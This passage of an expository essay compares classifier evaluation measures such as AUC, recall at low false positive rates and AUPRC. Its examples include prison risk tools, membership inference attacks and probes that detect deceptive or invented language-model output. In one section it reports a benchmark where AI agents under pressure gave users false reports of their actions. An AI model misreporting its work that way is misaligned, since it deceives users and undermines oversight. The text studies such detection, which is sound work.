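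where $p$ is the base rate and $c$ the cost proportion. Suppose that 10 percent of patients are sick and that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as treating a healthy one, so $c$ is 0.2. The doctor should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to 2.25. At that point a patient's odds of being sick are 2.25 times the overall odds of 1 to 9, or 1 to 4, which is a 20 percent chance. Manski's own rule, to treat when the chance of illness exceeds a threshold set by the patient's welfare, gives the same 20 percent. A doctor who knows the base rate and the costs can therefore make coherent use of the curve.

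Manski grants that Bayes' theorem turns the two rates into the chance of illness given a positive test, if the base rate is known and the rates carry over to the patients in question. But he objects that researchers often measure the rates in special groups, and that the base rate is often hard to estimate. Errors in the base rate can matter a great deal. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) gives a rough illustration for a violence prediction tool with an AUC of about 0.70. When the tool labels someone high-risk, it is right about 70 percent of the time if half of the population is violent, and about 10 percent of the time if 3 percent is.

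Manski's formulas also allow a different threshold for each patient, because patients value outcomes differently, whereas each point on the ROC curve applies one threshold to everybody.

The reply works for the ROC curve but much less well for the area under it. A user can combine the base rate and costs with a point on the curve, but the area does not show which point the user would choose. So Manski's objection is too strong as a criticism of ROC curves, but it is mostly right when a doctor has only an AUC figure.

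### The dispute over risk scores in prisons and schools

Agencies that score people for risk often have little more than AUC figures for comparing tools. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a systematic review that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, and a review that found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for nine sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people.

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues (2023), in *The Misuse of AUC*, argue that government agencies misuse the measure. Three of the five authors work at the American Civil Liberties Union, which has campaigned against some of the tools. An agency typically picks a model by its AUC and sets the thresholds afterwards, so a public debate about thresholds starts from a model that AUC has already selected. Yet every threshold implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and they think that policymakers and the people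 affected should make that judgement in the open. (Their printed cost formula swaps the sizes of the two classes, but the argument does not depend on it.)

Small ranked lists support the argument. In the notation used for the ten applicants, one pair is 1110101000 and 1011110000. The first list has the higher AUC, 0.88 against 0.84, but at each list's best threshold the first classifies 80 percent of cases correctly and the second 90 percent.

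Their main case is PATTERN, a tool that the US Department of Justice uses to sort federal prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk of rearrest or return to custody. The category affects how easily a prisoner can earn credits towards early release. The 2019 report on its development used AUC as the primary measure and described PATTERN as "15% more predictive" than other tools because its AUCs were about 15 percent higher. That percentage has no clear meaning, since an AUC of 0.78 is 15 percent above one of 0.68, but the corresponding Gini coefficient of 0.56 is 56 percent above 0.36.

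The four-step check puts PATTERN in the column for independent decisions, where AUC does not appear, because the department assigns each prisoner a category separately, with no quota, and has changed the cut points several times. PATTERN's AUC also does not show how a cut point weighs missed cases against wrongly labelled men. Of the men in the training data whom version 1.3 would have labelled high-risk for violence, only 35 percent were later rearrested or returned to custody. If risk rises with the score, a man at the bottom edge of that category has at most a 35 percent chance of either. The cut point then minimises expected loss only for someone who thinks a missed case is nearly twice as bad as a wrongly labelled man, or worse.

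Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues are less convincing when they use AUC to estimate accuracy. They infer an average error rate of around 7.5 percent from PATTERN's AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for violent offences and a base rate of 15 percent. This assumes that all rankings with the same number of errors are equally likely, which isn't true of real scores. If the scores in each class followed bell curves of equal width, the lowest possible error rate at that AUC and base rate would be about 14 percent, compared with 15 percent from labelling nobody high-risk.

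Baker and colleagues replied a year later. They too have a stake, since they have written dozens of papers on predictive models, many using AUC, and two of them helped to build models that predict which pupils will drop out of school. They object to treating accuracy as the standard by which to judge AUC, because accuracy counts both kinds of error equally and depends heavily on the base rate. They are right about that, though the three-loan example shows that the case against AUC can do without accuracy. (They are wrong to add that accuracy has no simple formula for a confidence interval. At a fixed threshold it is a proportion, and the standard formulas for proportions apply.)

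Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe a Wisconsin system that predicted dropout accurately but had no effect on graduation rates, gave more false alarms for Black and Latino pupils, and came with little training for teachers. Baker and colleagues reply that no choice of metric would have fixed the teaching or the training. Their main argument is that any metric used alone has most of the same faults as AUC, though they agree that a fixed pass mark, such as an AUC of 0.7, is bad practice. *Qualitätsmaße binärer Klassifikationen im Bereich kriminalprognostischer Instrumente der vierten Generation* (2018), a German study of tools for predicting reoffending, gives each side some support. It finds that AUC can differ unacceptably from precision among the k highest-scoring people, which is closer to how judges decide, but it also warns against relying on precision alone.

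The answer works for bias and poor interventions, but not for thresholds. Users must choose a threshold to calculate a measure such as net benefit. They can calculate AUC without choosing one, which is a fault that net benefit lacks.

Baker and colleagues use partial AUC, the area under only part of the ROC curve, when equal rank weights don't fit the decision. In their example, a model predicts which students will fail a course. Its performance when it flags 90 percent of students is probably irrelevant, but its performance when it flags 5 percent may matter a great deal. They prefer a range to a single threshold because the data may change after the model goes into use, and a model that works well across neighbouring thresholds is safer. They also want one number per model, since people can't rank models by looking at whole curves that cross.

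These are good reasons to average over a range, but somebody still has to choose the range. If a school has tutoring places for between 5 and 20 percent of its students, its decision belongs in the quota column and AUC weights the right quantity, but only 15 percent of that weight falls where the school will act. To use partial AUC, the school must first specify that range. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues ask for much the same thing. They conclude that practitioners should choose measures for the task at hand, "which may or may not include AUC", although Baker and colleagues read them as repeatedly calling for an end to AUC.

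## Judging detectors of rare events

When the target is a rare event, far less of AUC's weight falls on usable thresholds than when a school has tutoring places for some of its students. Suppose a company handles a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and has staff to review about 2,000. It can flag 0.2 percent of the messages, so 99.8 percent of AUC's weight falls on thresholds that would flag more messages than its staff can review.

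### The left edge of the ROC curve

When positives are rare, nearly every case is a negative, so the share of cases flagged is almost the same as the false positive rate. The company has 999,000 harmless messages, so each 0.1 percent of false positive rate adds 999 false alarms. At a rate of 1 percent, it would get almost ten false alarms for every harmful message caught, even if the detector caught them all. Only the far left of the ROC curve is useful to this company.

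The strip under the ROC curve at low false positive rates can hardly affect AUC. Its area is at most its width, because the true positive rate never exceeds 1. False positive rates up to 1 percent can therefore contribute at most 0.01 to AUC, and rates up to 0.1 percent at most 0.001.

In an extreme case, a detector might rank 1 percent of the harmless messages above every harmful one and the rest below every harmful one. The ROC curve would run along the bottom to a false positive rate of 0.01, then jump to the top, so AUC would be 0.99. The company's reviewers would have to read 9,990 harmless messages before they reached the first harmful one.

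### Two detectors with the same AUC

A less artificial example uses two detectors whose scores are normally distributed within each class. Both give the negatives a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Detector 1 gives the positives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and detector 2 gives them a mean of 2.372 and a standard deviation of 2. The AUC is Φ(1.5/√2) for detector 1 and Φ(2.372/√5) for detector 2, and both equal 0.856.

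Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent is the share of positives that score above the threshold exceeded by 0.1 percent of negatives. Both detectors have the same distribution of negative scores, so this threshold is 3.090 for both. It is 1.59 standard deviations above detector 1's average positive, and because the positives follow a bell curve, detector 1's recall is 5.6 percent. The threshold is only (3.090 − 2.372)/2 = 0.36 standard deviations above detector 2's average positive, which gives a recall of 36 percent.

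| False positive rate | Threshold | Recall, detector 1 | Recall, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.056 | 0.360 |
| 1% | 2.326 | 0.204 | 0.509 |
| 10% | 1.282 | 0.586 | 0.707 |
| 26.5% | 0.628 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.933 | 0.882 |

With the threshold at 3.090, the company gets 999 false alarms a day from either detector. Detector 1 catches 56 of the 1,000 harmful messages, so about 5 percent of its flags are correct. Detector 2 catches 360, and about 26 percent of its flags are correct. Detector 1 is better at a false positive rate of 50 percent, where it catches 933 harmful messages against 882. To benefit from that, the company would have to review half a million messages a day.

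The AUCs are equal because Detector 2's large lead over a narrow range of false positive rates cancels Detector 1's small lead over a wide range. Detector 2's true positive rate is more than 0.3 higher at some false positive rates below 1 percent, but that region adds only about 0.003 to its AUC advantage. Detector 1 makes up the difference at false positive rates above 26.5 percent, where its lead never exceeds 0.055.

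The gap between the detectors grows if the company wants at least half of its flags to be correct. Detector 2 does this at a threshold of about 3.43, where it catches roughly 300 harmful messages a day and raises roughly 300 false alarms. Detector 1 needs a threshold above 5, where it catches about one harmful message in 7,500, which on most days means none. Detector 1 gives all harmful messages moderately high scores, whereas Detector 2 scores blatant ones far above any ordinary message but often misses subtle ones.

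In general, AUC confines recall at a low false positive rate only to a wide range. Suppose the ROC curve has no dents and passes through a false positive rate $x$ and a recall $r$. It then lies on or above the straight lines that join this point to the two corners, so AUC is at least $(1 + r - x)/2$. If $r$ is below one half, the largest possible area comes from a curve that climbs straight from the origin through the point to the top and then runs flat, which gives $1 - x/(2r)$. Rearranging the two limits gives

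$$\frac{x}{2(1-\text{AUC})} \;\le\; r \;\le\; 2\,\text{AUC} - 1 + x$$

where the limit on the left applies as long as it comes to less than one half. For an AUC of 0.856 and a false positive rate of 1 percent, recall can be anything from 3.5 to 72 percent. Even an AUC of 0.99 guarantees a recall of only 5 percent at a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, and if the curve may have dents, as in the extreme case above, it guarantees nothing.

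### Precision and the base rate

The share of flags that are correct depends on three numbers, and AUC is not one of them:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p}{p}\cdot\dfrac{\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}}}$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, and TPR/FPR is the likelihood ratio of the flag, or how many times more often the detector flags a positive than a negative. At a threshold of 3.090, detector 2 has a ratio of 360. Its AUC is 0.856 at every base rate, but the share of its flags that are correct falls from 98 percent when one case in ten is positive to 78 percent at one in a hundred, 26 percent at one in a thousand and 3.5 percent at one in ten thousand.

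*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* applies this formula to tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial. As a rough illustration for an AUC of about 0.70, it gives precisions of about 70, 25 and 10 percent at base rates of 50, 10 and 3 percent. It states no threshold, and the figures do not quite fit a single one, since they imply likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.0 and 3.6. If the scores of violent and non-violent defendants followed bell curves of equal width, the three thresholds would flag about 19, 10 and 5 percent of the people who would not be violent. A fixed likelihood ratio of 3 would give precisions of 75, 25 and 8.5 percent, so rounding may explain much of the mismatch, and precision would still fall steeply with the base rate.

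The paper's other calculation fixes the threshold at the "high risk" flag of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, for 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS flagged 39.6 percent of those later arrested for violence and 9.2 percent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4.3.

| Base rate | Precision of the flag |
|---|---|
| 17.3% (Broward County) | 47% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 3% | 12% |
| 2% | 8% |

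The formula reproduces all four figures, but only the top row is an observed result. The other rows assume that the flag's two rates stay the same. The Broward County data use a broader definition of violence than the base rates of 2 to 5 percent do, so a flag might do better or worse on the narrower outcome.

At a base rate of 3 percent, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. A stricter threshold usually raises the ratio but catches fewer true cases. If the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.70, a threshold strict enough to reach 32 would catch about two in every 100,000 of the people who go on to be violent. A tool with the same AUC could do much better if a small group of dangerous people scored far above everybody else, as some positives do under detector 2. A court can't tell from an AUC of 0.70 which kind of tool it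 has.

### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A simple way to compare detectors like the two in the table is to measure their recall at the highest false positive rate the user can accept. To find that rate, the user divides the number of false alarms they can handle by the number of negatives they expect, which for the company is about 1,000/999,000, or 0.1 percent. They then set each detector's threshold so that this share of negatives scores above it.

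Like AUC, this measure doesn't depend on the base rate, so each user can combine it with their own base rate to get precision. Unlike AUC, it reflects performance at only one threshold, and measuring it well takes many negatives. It is also useful to plot the whole left edge of the ROC curve. Some researchers draw the curve with logarithmic axes, and Howard and colleagues recommend plotting one divided by the false positive rate against the true positive rate when several models have AUCs above about 0.9, to make small but important differences visible.

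Researchers in machine-learning privacy argued for this change of measure. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whether a particular record, such as a patient's notes, was in a model's training data. The positives are the training records. The simplest attack classifies a record as training data if the model's error on it is low.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, and ran the attack on those pictures and 25,000 others. It guessed correctly whether a picture was in the training data about 60 percent of the time. But it was right only 48 percent of the time on the 1 percent of pictures with the lowest error, the ones it was most confident were in the training data. Its recall was no better than chance at any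 false positive rate below 20 percent. The attack beat chance overall because it correctly ruled out pictures with a very high error, which were never in the training data.

An attacker who wants to expose somebody needs to be sure about only a few records. Carlini and colleagues imagine an attack that identifies 0.1 percent of the training records with certainty and guesses at random about the others. They put its AUC at about 51 percent. The correct figure is 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 50.05 percent, which strengthens their case, because it puts an attack that is dangerous for one person in a thousand even closer to the 50 percent of random guessing.

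Their own attack, LiRA, accounts for some pictures being easy for any model. It trains many extra models, half with the picture and half without, and checks which group the target model's confidence resembles. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-10. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate at one threshold. Like AUC, it gives mistakes the same weight wherever they fall in the list.

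| Attack | Balanced accuracy | Recall at 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low error (Yeom and colleagues) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

LiRA is best in both columns, but the other three attacks rank in the opposite order from one column to the other. The attack by Long and colleagues makes confident guesses only about the unusual pictures it picks out, so it can't have a high average.

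Later work gives AUC itself next to recall. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, introduced an attack called RMIA, which needs fewer extra models, and compared it with earlier ones at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent. With one extra model on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten target models, the results were:

| Attack | AUC | Recall at 0.01% false positive rate |
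|---|---|---|
| Attack-P (no extra model) | 0.582 | 0.01% |
| Attack-R | 0.637 | 0.07% |
| LiRA | 0.532 | 0.48% |
| RMIA | 0.686 | 1.19% |

LiRA has the lowest AUC in the table, ten points below Attack-R, but about seven times Attack-R's recall. With 127 extra models, Attack-R was still nine points ahead on AUC, but the recalls were 1.52 and 1.37 percent, a difference well within the variation between target models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues note that this version of LiRA, which never trains on the picture in question, did much worse in their experiments than in the original paper. The contrast between AUC and recall doesn't depend on that, because both columns come from the same runs. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes LiRA as widely regarded as the best attack of its type at extremely low false positive rates.

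The choice of measure also affects which model looks most vulnerable. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA against language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The model with 85 million parameters had the highest AUC, 0.699, compared with 0.689 for the one with 302 million. But recall rose with size from 10 million to 302 million parameters at every fixed false positive rate they examined, so the 302-million model leaks more by that measure. They warn that the recalls are tiny and that a few records being classified differently between training runs could matter a lot. The 0.01 gap in AUC is also weak evidence.

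Rankings by AUC and by recall at a low false positive rate can differ more for attacks in the middle of the field. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) tested eight attacks on language models fine-tuned on clinical notes, among other texts. On one of these models, Qwen-3-0.6B, their own attack did best, with an AUC of 0.884 and a recall of 38 percent at a false positive rate of 1 percent. SPV-MIA came third on AUC, with 0.836, but seventh on recall, with 13 percent. An attack using the zlib compression program had a lower AUC, 0.784, but a recall of 24 percent. An auditor who chose SPV-MIA over the zlib attack for its higher AUC would find about half as many of the exposed records at that false positive rate.

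### Detectors of deceptive and invented answers

Developers of AI systems have a similar problem when they look for rare bad behaviour in a language model's output. One detector that takes little compute is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model as it processes a text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise conversations in which a lot is at stake for someone. They used either logistic regression or the difference between the two classes' averages. One probe learns how much weight to give each token (a word or part of a word), and the others either read only the last token or average over all tokens.

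They first tested the probes on held-out examples of the synthetic requests used in training, and then on 2,984 real conversations.

| Probe | AUC, synthetic | Recall at 1% false positive rate, synthetic | AUC, real | Recall at 1% false positive rate, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, learned attention | 0.996 | 0.944 | 0.755 | 0.073 |
| Logistic regression, average | 0.993 | 0.862 | 0.774 | 0.051 |
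| Logistic regression, last token | 0.968 | 0.684 | 0.686 | 0.055 |
| Difference of averages, all tokens | 0.962 | 0.398 | 0.737 | 0.023 |
| Difference of averages, last token | 0.885 | 0.306 | 0.687 | 0.025 |

On the synthetic requests, AUC and recall rank the probes in the same order, but the third and fourth probes have nearly equal AUCs even though the third catches 68 percent of the positives and the fourth 40 percent. On the real conversations, the two rankings differ. The probe with the best AUC is third on recall, and the one with the worst AUC is second.

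Some of these results are uncertain. About 1,500 of the real conversations are low-stakes, so a false positive rate of 1 percent means only some 15 false alarms, and Bajwa and Poesio give no margins of error for recall. The second and third places are separated by about six conversations, which is negligible. The gap is larger between the last-token logistic probe, which catches about 80 high-stakes conversations, and the averaging probe built from a difference of averages, which catches about 35 even though its AUC is 0.05 higher.

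Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUC partly because no single threshold is comparable across probes that score on different scales. This is a good reason to avoid accuracy at a common threshold, but not to avoid recall at a fixed false positive rate, which uses a separate threshold for each probe.

A single detector can also have a high AUC but low recall at a low false positive rate. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure with conflicting orders or broken tools. A language model judged whether each agent's report to the user matched what it had done. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to detect false claims in these reports and tested it on 37 runs with a false claim and 295 without. The probe had an AUC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 runs with a false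 claim at a false positive rate of 1 percent, 21 at 2 percent, and all 37 at 5 percent.

A combined detector for three kinds of deception had a lower AUC, 0.943, and lower recall at all three rates, so AUC and recall ranked the two detectors the same way. But the detectors have different targets, and the recall figures are rough because each detector was tested on fewer than 40 positives.

The false positive rates are measured per turn of an honest agent's work, while recall is measured per run, so the stated rates understate how often a user who reviews whole runs would see a false alarm. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1 percent per turn would produce a false alarm in about 15 percent of honest runs of that length.

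The base rate also varies between models in the benchmark. Under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro deceived the user in 24.8 percent of the runs that the judge could decide, and GPT-6 Astra in 1.7 percent. Suppose, generously, that the probe caught 57 percent of deceptive runs by either model and flagged 2 percent of honest ones. About 90 percent of its flags would be correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 33 percent for GPT-6 Astra. A larger share of the flags would be false for the less deceptive model, even though the AUC would be the same.

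Detectors often rank in the same order by AUC and by recall at a fixed false positive rate. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares ways of spotting invented names, dates and references in long answers from language models. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its next word, had an AUC of 0.742 and a recall of 29 percent at a false positive rate of 10 percent. A linear probe had 0.854 and 59 percent, and a probe trained together with small adjustments to the model had 0.894 and 68 percent. Choosing by AUC would have picked the detector with the highest recall. But a false positive rate of 10 percent is high for this job, since an answer with 40 correct names and dates would get about four false flags, and the best detector at that rate may not be the best at 1 percent.

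Some researchers distrust AUC when positives are rare. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) looks for the first token of each invented passage. It warns that AUC can be overly optimistic when only 2.4 percent of tokens are positive, and relies mainly on the area under the precision-recall curve. The warning is reasonable, but the optimism comes from readers who take a high AUC to mean that most flags will be right.

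*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, keeps AUC as its main metric because its goal is to measure how well a model's internal states separate truthful from deceptive answers, regardless of threshold. AUC is a fair choice for that purpose, but such results are not enough to choose a detector for a live system. A working lie detector needs strict limits on false positives, which the study leaves to later research. The study also reports recall at a probability threshold of 0.5, but that isn't enough either, because a detector that flags almost every answer also has high recall.

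## Choosing a measure with suitable weights

Recall at a fixed false positive rate puts all the weight on one threshold, while AUC spreads it evenly over the whole list. Many users need something in between. A clinic may know that it will examine between 2 and 10 percent of its patients. Because those patients compete for places, the clinic needs a measure that weights ranks. A lender may know only that a default costs two to four times as much as a lost customer. It decides each application separately, so it needs a measure that weights error costs.

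### Precision and recall at k

Precision at k is the share of the top k cases that are positive, and recall at k is the share of all positives that are in the top k. Both suit a user who knows the quota, because they rank models in the same order as expected loss, however large the loss from each type of error. For a lender with funds for three loans, precision is 2/3 with model A (1011101000) and 1 with model B (1110001010).

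Precision at k has the weakness of ignoring everyone ranked below place k. If the lender picks B and then finds money for five loans, three of the five borrowers repay, compared with four under A. The measure is also coarse, so one applicant can decide the comparison. It depends on the base rate too, so a figure from one population is a poor guide to performance in another.

### Partial and weighted AUC

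A user who is unsure of the threshold but can rule out part of the ROC curve can use partial AUC, the area under the curve between two false positive rates. McClish proposed it in 1989. Dividing the area by the width of the range gives the average true positive rate over that range. Which of two models has the higher partial AUC can depend on where the range ends.

| False positive rates | Model A | Model B | Largest possible area |
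|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 1 |

Model B is ahead until the range reaches 0.5, and A is ahead beyond that.

Flores and colleagues object that it is unclear why anyone would want to limit the false positive rate, or why equal weights within the limits give a meaningful average. This objection is too strong when positives are rare. The company that screens messages can handle about 1,000 false alarms a day, which limits its false positive rate. With so few positives, this rate is almost the same as the share of messages flagged. The objection has more force when the classes are balanced. A false positive rate of at most 0.2 allows up to five loans with model A but only four with model B, so the same range covers different decisions.

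Weighted AUC replaces the sharp limits with a density $g$ over false positive rates:

$$\int_0^1 \text{TPR}(x)\,g(x)\,dx$$

where $\text{TPR}(x)$ is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of $x$. Baranovski credits versions of this idea to Wieand and colleagues (1989) and to Li and Fine (2010). A flat density gives AUC, a density that is flat over a range gives partial AUC divided by its width, and a spike gives recall at a fixed false positive rate.

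The user has to justify the shape of $g$, because it can change which model scores higher. With $g(x) = 2(1-x)$, which falls steadily to zero, model A scores 0.656 and model B 0.640. With $g(x) = 3(1-x)^2$, which falls faster, A scores 0.550 and B 0.614. Few lenders could explain why they chose one density over the other. Like AUC, any fixed density over false positive rates also implies weights on error costs that vary between models.

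### The policy Youden index

Baranovski proposes starting from what the user will do. Write $\pi(s)$ for the probability that the user acts on a case with score $s$, and assume that it never falls as the score rises. The policy Youden index is the expected share of positives the user acts on minus the expected share of negatives:

$$J_\pi = \text{E}[\pi(S_1)] - \text{E}[\pi(S_0)]$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_0$ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative. For a policy with one threshold, $J_\pi$ is the ordinary Youden index. For an uncertain policy, it is the Youden index averaged over thresholds, with each threshold weighted by how much $\pi$ rises there.

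Suppose the lender is equally likely to have funds for two, three or four loans. The top two applicants are certain to get a loan, the third has a chance of 2/3 and the fourth a chance of 1/3. Under model A, the lender approves an expected 0.40 of repayers and 0.20 of defaulters, so $J_\pi$ is 0.20. Under model B, the shares are 0.53 and 0.07, so $J_\pi$ is 0.47. Like AUC, $J_\pi$ can be calculated without predicted probabilities or a base rate.

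Baranovski also defines a weighted AUC that counts each pair according to how differently the policy treats its two members. If the policy is to approve the top three, only pairs with one applicant approved and one refused count. Model A orders 8 of its 11 such pairs correctly and model B all 15, so their weighted AUCs are 0.73 and 1. But the number of pairs that count depends on the model, and Baranovski warns that weighted AUC can therefore reverse the order of two models. In his example, a lender uses one of two other models, C and D, on five repayers and five defaulters, and approves everyone with more than a 70 percent chance of repaying.

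| | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | Policy Youden index | Weighted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Model D | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.86 |

C gets a perfect ratio because the single loan it leads to leaves only five pairs to judge.

The warning is right, but the example is awkward. If the lender chose 70 percent because of its costs, its cost proportion is 0.7. C turns away four repayers, at a cost of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. D leads to one default and two lost repayers, at a cost of 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3. C is slightly better for this lender, and the ratio favors it only by luck. The policy Youden index goes wrong here because it weights the two classes equally, which with balanced classes means equal costs. When costs are known, Baranovski's remedy is to multiply the share of negatives by a constant before subtracting it. The constant is $c(1-p)/((1-c)p)$, or 2.33 here,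 and the index becomes 0.20 for C and 0.13 for D.

If D had led to four good loans and one bad one, its cost would have been 1.0, lower than C's 1.2, but the ratio would still have put C ahead, by 1 to 0.94. The corrected index puts D ahead in that case.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and researchers often abbreviate the area under it to AUPRC. It is the average precision when the threshold falls at the score of a random positive. McDermott and colleagues write it in a form that makes it easy to compare with AUC. With $t$ at the score of a random positive,

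$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \text{E}\left[\text{FPR}(t)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-p)\,\text{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{\text{share flagged at } t}\right]$$

AUPRC weights the false positive rate at each threshold by the inverse of the share of cases flagged at that threshold. A given false positive rate therefore counts fifty times as much at a threshold that flags 1 percent of cases as at one that flags 50 percent.

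For the ten applicants, model A's precision at its five repayers is 1, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/7, which gives an average (AUPRC) of 0.786. Model B's average is higher, at 0.825, from values of 1, 1, 1, 4/7 and 5/9. Swapping A's second and third applicants would raise its AUPRC by 0.067, but swapping its sixth and seventh would raise it by only 0.024. Either swap would add 0.04 to its AUC.

A correction nearer the top of the ranking usually raises AUPRC more than one lower down. McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that it always does, but there are exceptions. Moving the $T$-th positive from place $k+1$ to place $k$ adds $T/(k(k+1))$ to the sum of precisions, so the gain is larger when more positives rank above it. In the list 00001111101, moving the first positive up one place adds 0.0083 to AUPRC, while moving the last one up adds 0.0091. In their proof, McDermott and colleagues overlook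 that a correction also changes the share of cases flagged at the relevant threshold.

#### Class imbalance

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is a better measure than AUC whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, partly by using language models, and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and 135 of the other 257 cited only papers that do not make the claim.

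They reply that the choice depends on which mistakes matter. A chemist who can test only a few molecules cares about false positives near the top of the list, and AUPRC gives those the most weight. A doctor screening for early cancer wants to miss as few cases as possible, so she sets a low threshold, far down the list, where AUPRC gives mistakes the least weight. Useful molecules and early cancers are both rare, so rarity alone doesn't determine which measure to use.

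This is a good argument against treating imbalance as a sufficient reason. But the base rate still affects the weights, because it affects the share flagged. Replacing each defaulter in the two lists with ten identical ones lowers AUPRC to 0.38 for model A and 0.65 for model B, and widens the gap between them from 0.04 to 0.27. Replacing each repayer with ten identical ones instead puts A ahead, 0.9715 to 0.9712. The AUCs stay at 0.80 and 0.72 in both cases. A user who chooses by AUPRC should therefore measure it at the base rate expected where the model will be used.

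McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for the cancer doctor. AUC is the better of the two measures they compare, but it gives all mistakes equal weight, so a measure that gives more weight to mistakes at low thresholds would suit the doctor better.

#### Groups with different base rates

When two groups share a ranked list, members of the group with the higher base rate tend to fill the top. If a group's scores are calibrated, the fraction scoring above $\tau$ can't exceed the group's base rate divided by $\tau$. With a base rate of 1 percent, for example, at most 2 percent of the group can score above 0.5. McDermott and colleagues argue that selecting models by AUPRC therefore favours improvements within the group with the higher base rate. They prove that as the other group's base rate goes to zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most almost certainly lies within the high-rate group.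 Their experiments are more informative than this proof, which shows little on its own because a group with almost no positives has almost no misordered pairs for any measure to count.

The synthetic experiments used two groups of equal size, with base rates of 5 and 1 percent and a starting AUC of about 0.85. One procedure took 400 cases and corrected 50 misordered pairs of neighbours, one at a time. It chose a random pair when improving AUC and the highest-scoring pair when improving AUPRC. The other procedure reordered 200 cases over 25 rounds. In each round it tried a small set of random reorderings that moved no score more than three places, and kept the one with the best AUC or AUPRC.

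Over 20 random data sets, the two groups' AUCs rose together when the procedure improved overall AUC. When it improved AUPRC, the high-rate group gained much more, and in the reordering experiment the low-rate group's AUC fell. The first procedure nearly guarantees its result, because it always corrects the top pair when improving AUPRC. The reordering experiment is a fairer test, but with 100 cases and a base rate of 1 percent, the low-rate group has only about one positive. Its AUC therefore depends on the rank of a single case.

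In their real-data experiments, McDermott and colleagues used four public data sets to predict incomes above \$50,000, reoffending within two years, passing the bar exam and death in intensive care. In each data set, they compared men with women and one racial group with another, after cutting the larger group down to the size of the smaller. They trained boosted decision trees with ten different weights on the high-rate group and 50 random settings for each weight, repeating this on 20 random splits of the data. For each model, they measured overall AUC and AUPRC on validation data and the AUC gap between the groups on test data. If selecting by AUPRC favours the high-rate group, that gap should correlate more strongly with AUPRC than with overall AUC.

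The results were mixed where the groups' base rates were close, as with men and women in the bar exam data (96 and 95 percent). Where the base rates were further apart, the gap correlated more strongly with AUPRC. The largest ratio of base rates was 2.8, between men and women in the income data (30.1 and 10.7 percent), well below the ratio of 5 in the synthetic experiments. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the difference in base rates, with a rank correlation of 0.905. The effect was mild, and eight comparisons from four data sets are not much evidence, but they are enough to justify checking each group separately before choosing a model by AUPRC.

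McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when a scarce resource must reach every group fairly. A clinic that knows how many places it has can check fairness more directly by computing each group's recall when that many patients are selected.

### Net benefit at one threshold

Someone who decides case by case and knows the cost proportion needs the loss at a single threshold. Vickers and Elkin's decision curve analysis (2006), which doctors use to judge prediction models, expresses it as net benefit:

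$$\text{NB}(t) = p\,\text{TPR}(t) - (1-p)\,\text{FPR}(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The threshold $t$ is a probability, and it also sets the weight of a false positive. A lender with a threshold of 75 percent accepts one default for every three repaid loans, so a default weighs three times as much as a repaid loan. Approving model A's top five gives 0.4 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.1, and approving model B's top three gives 0.3. If a repaid loan earns \$1,000 and a default loses \$3,000, the profits are \$100 and \$300 per applicant.

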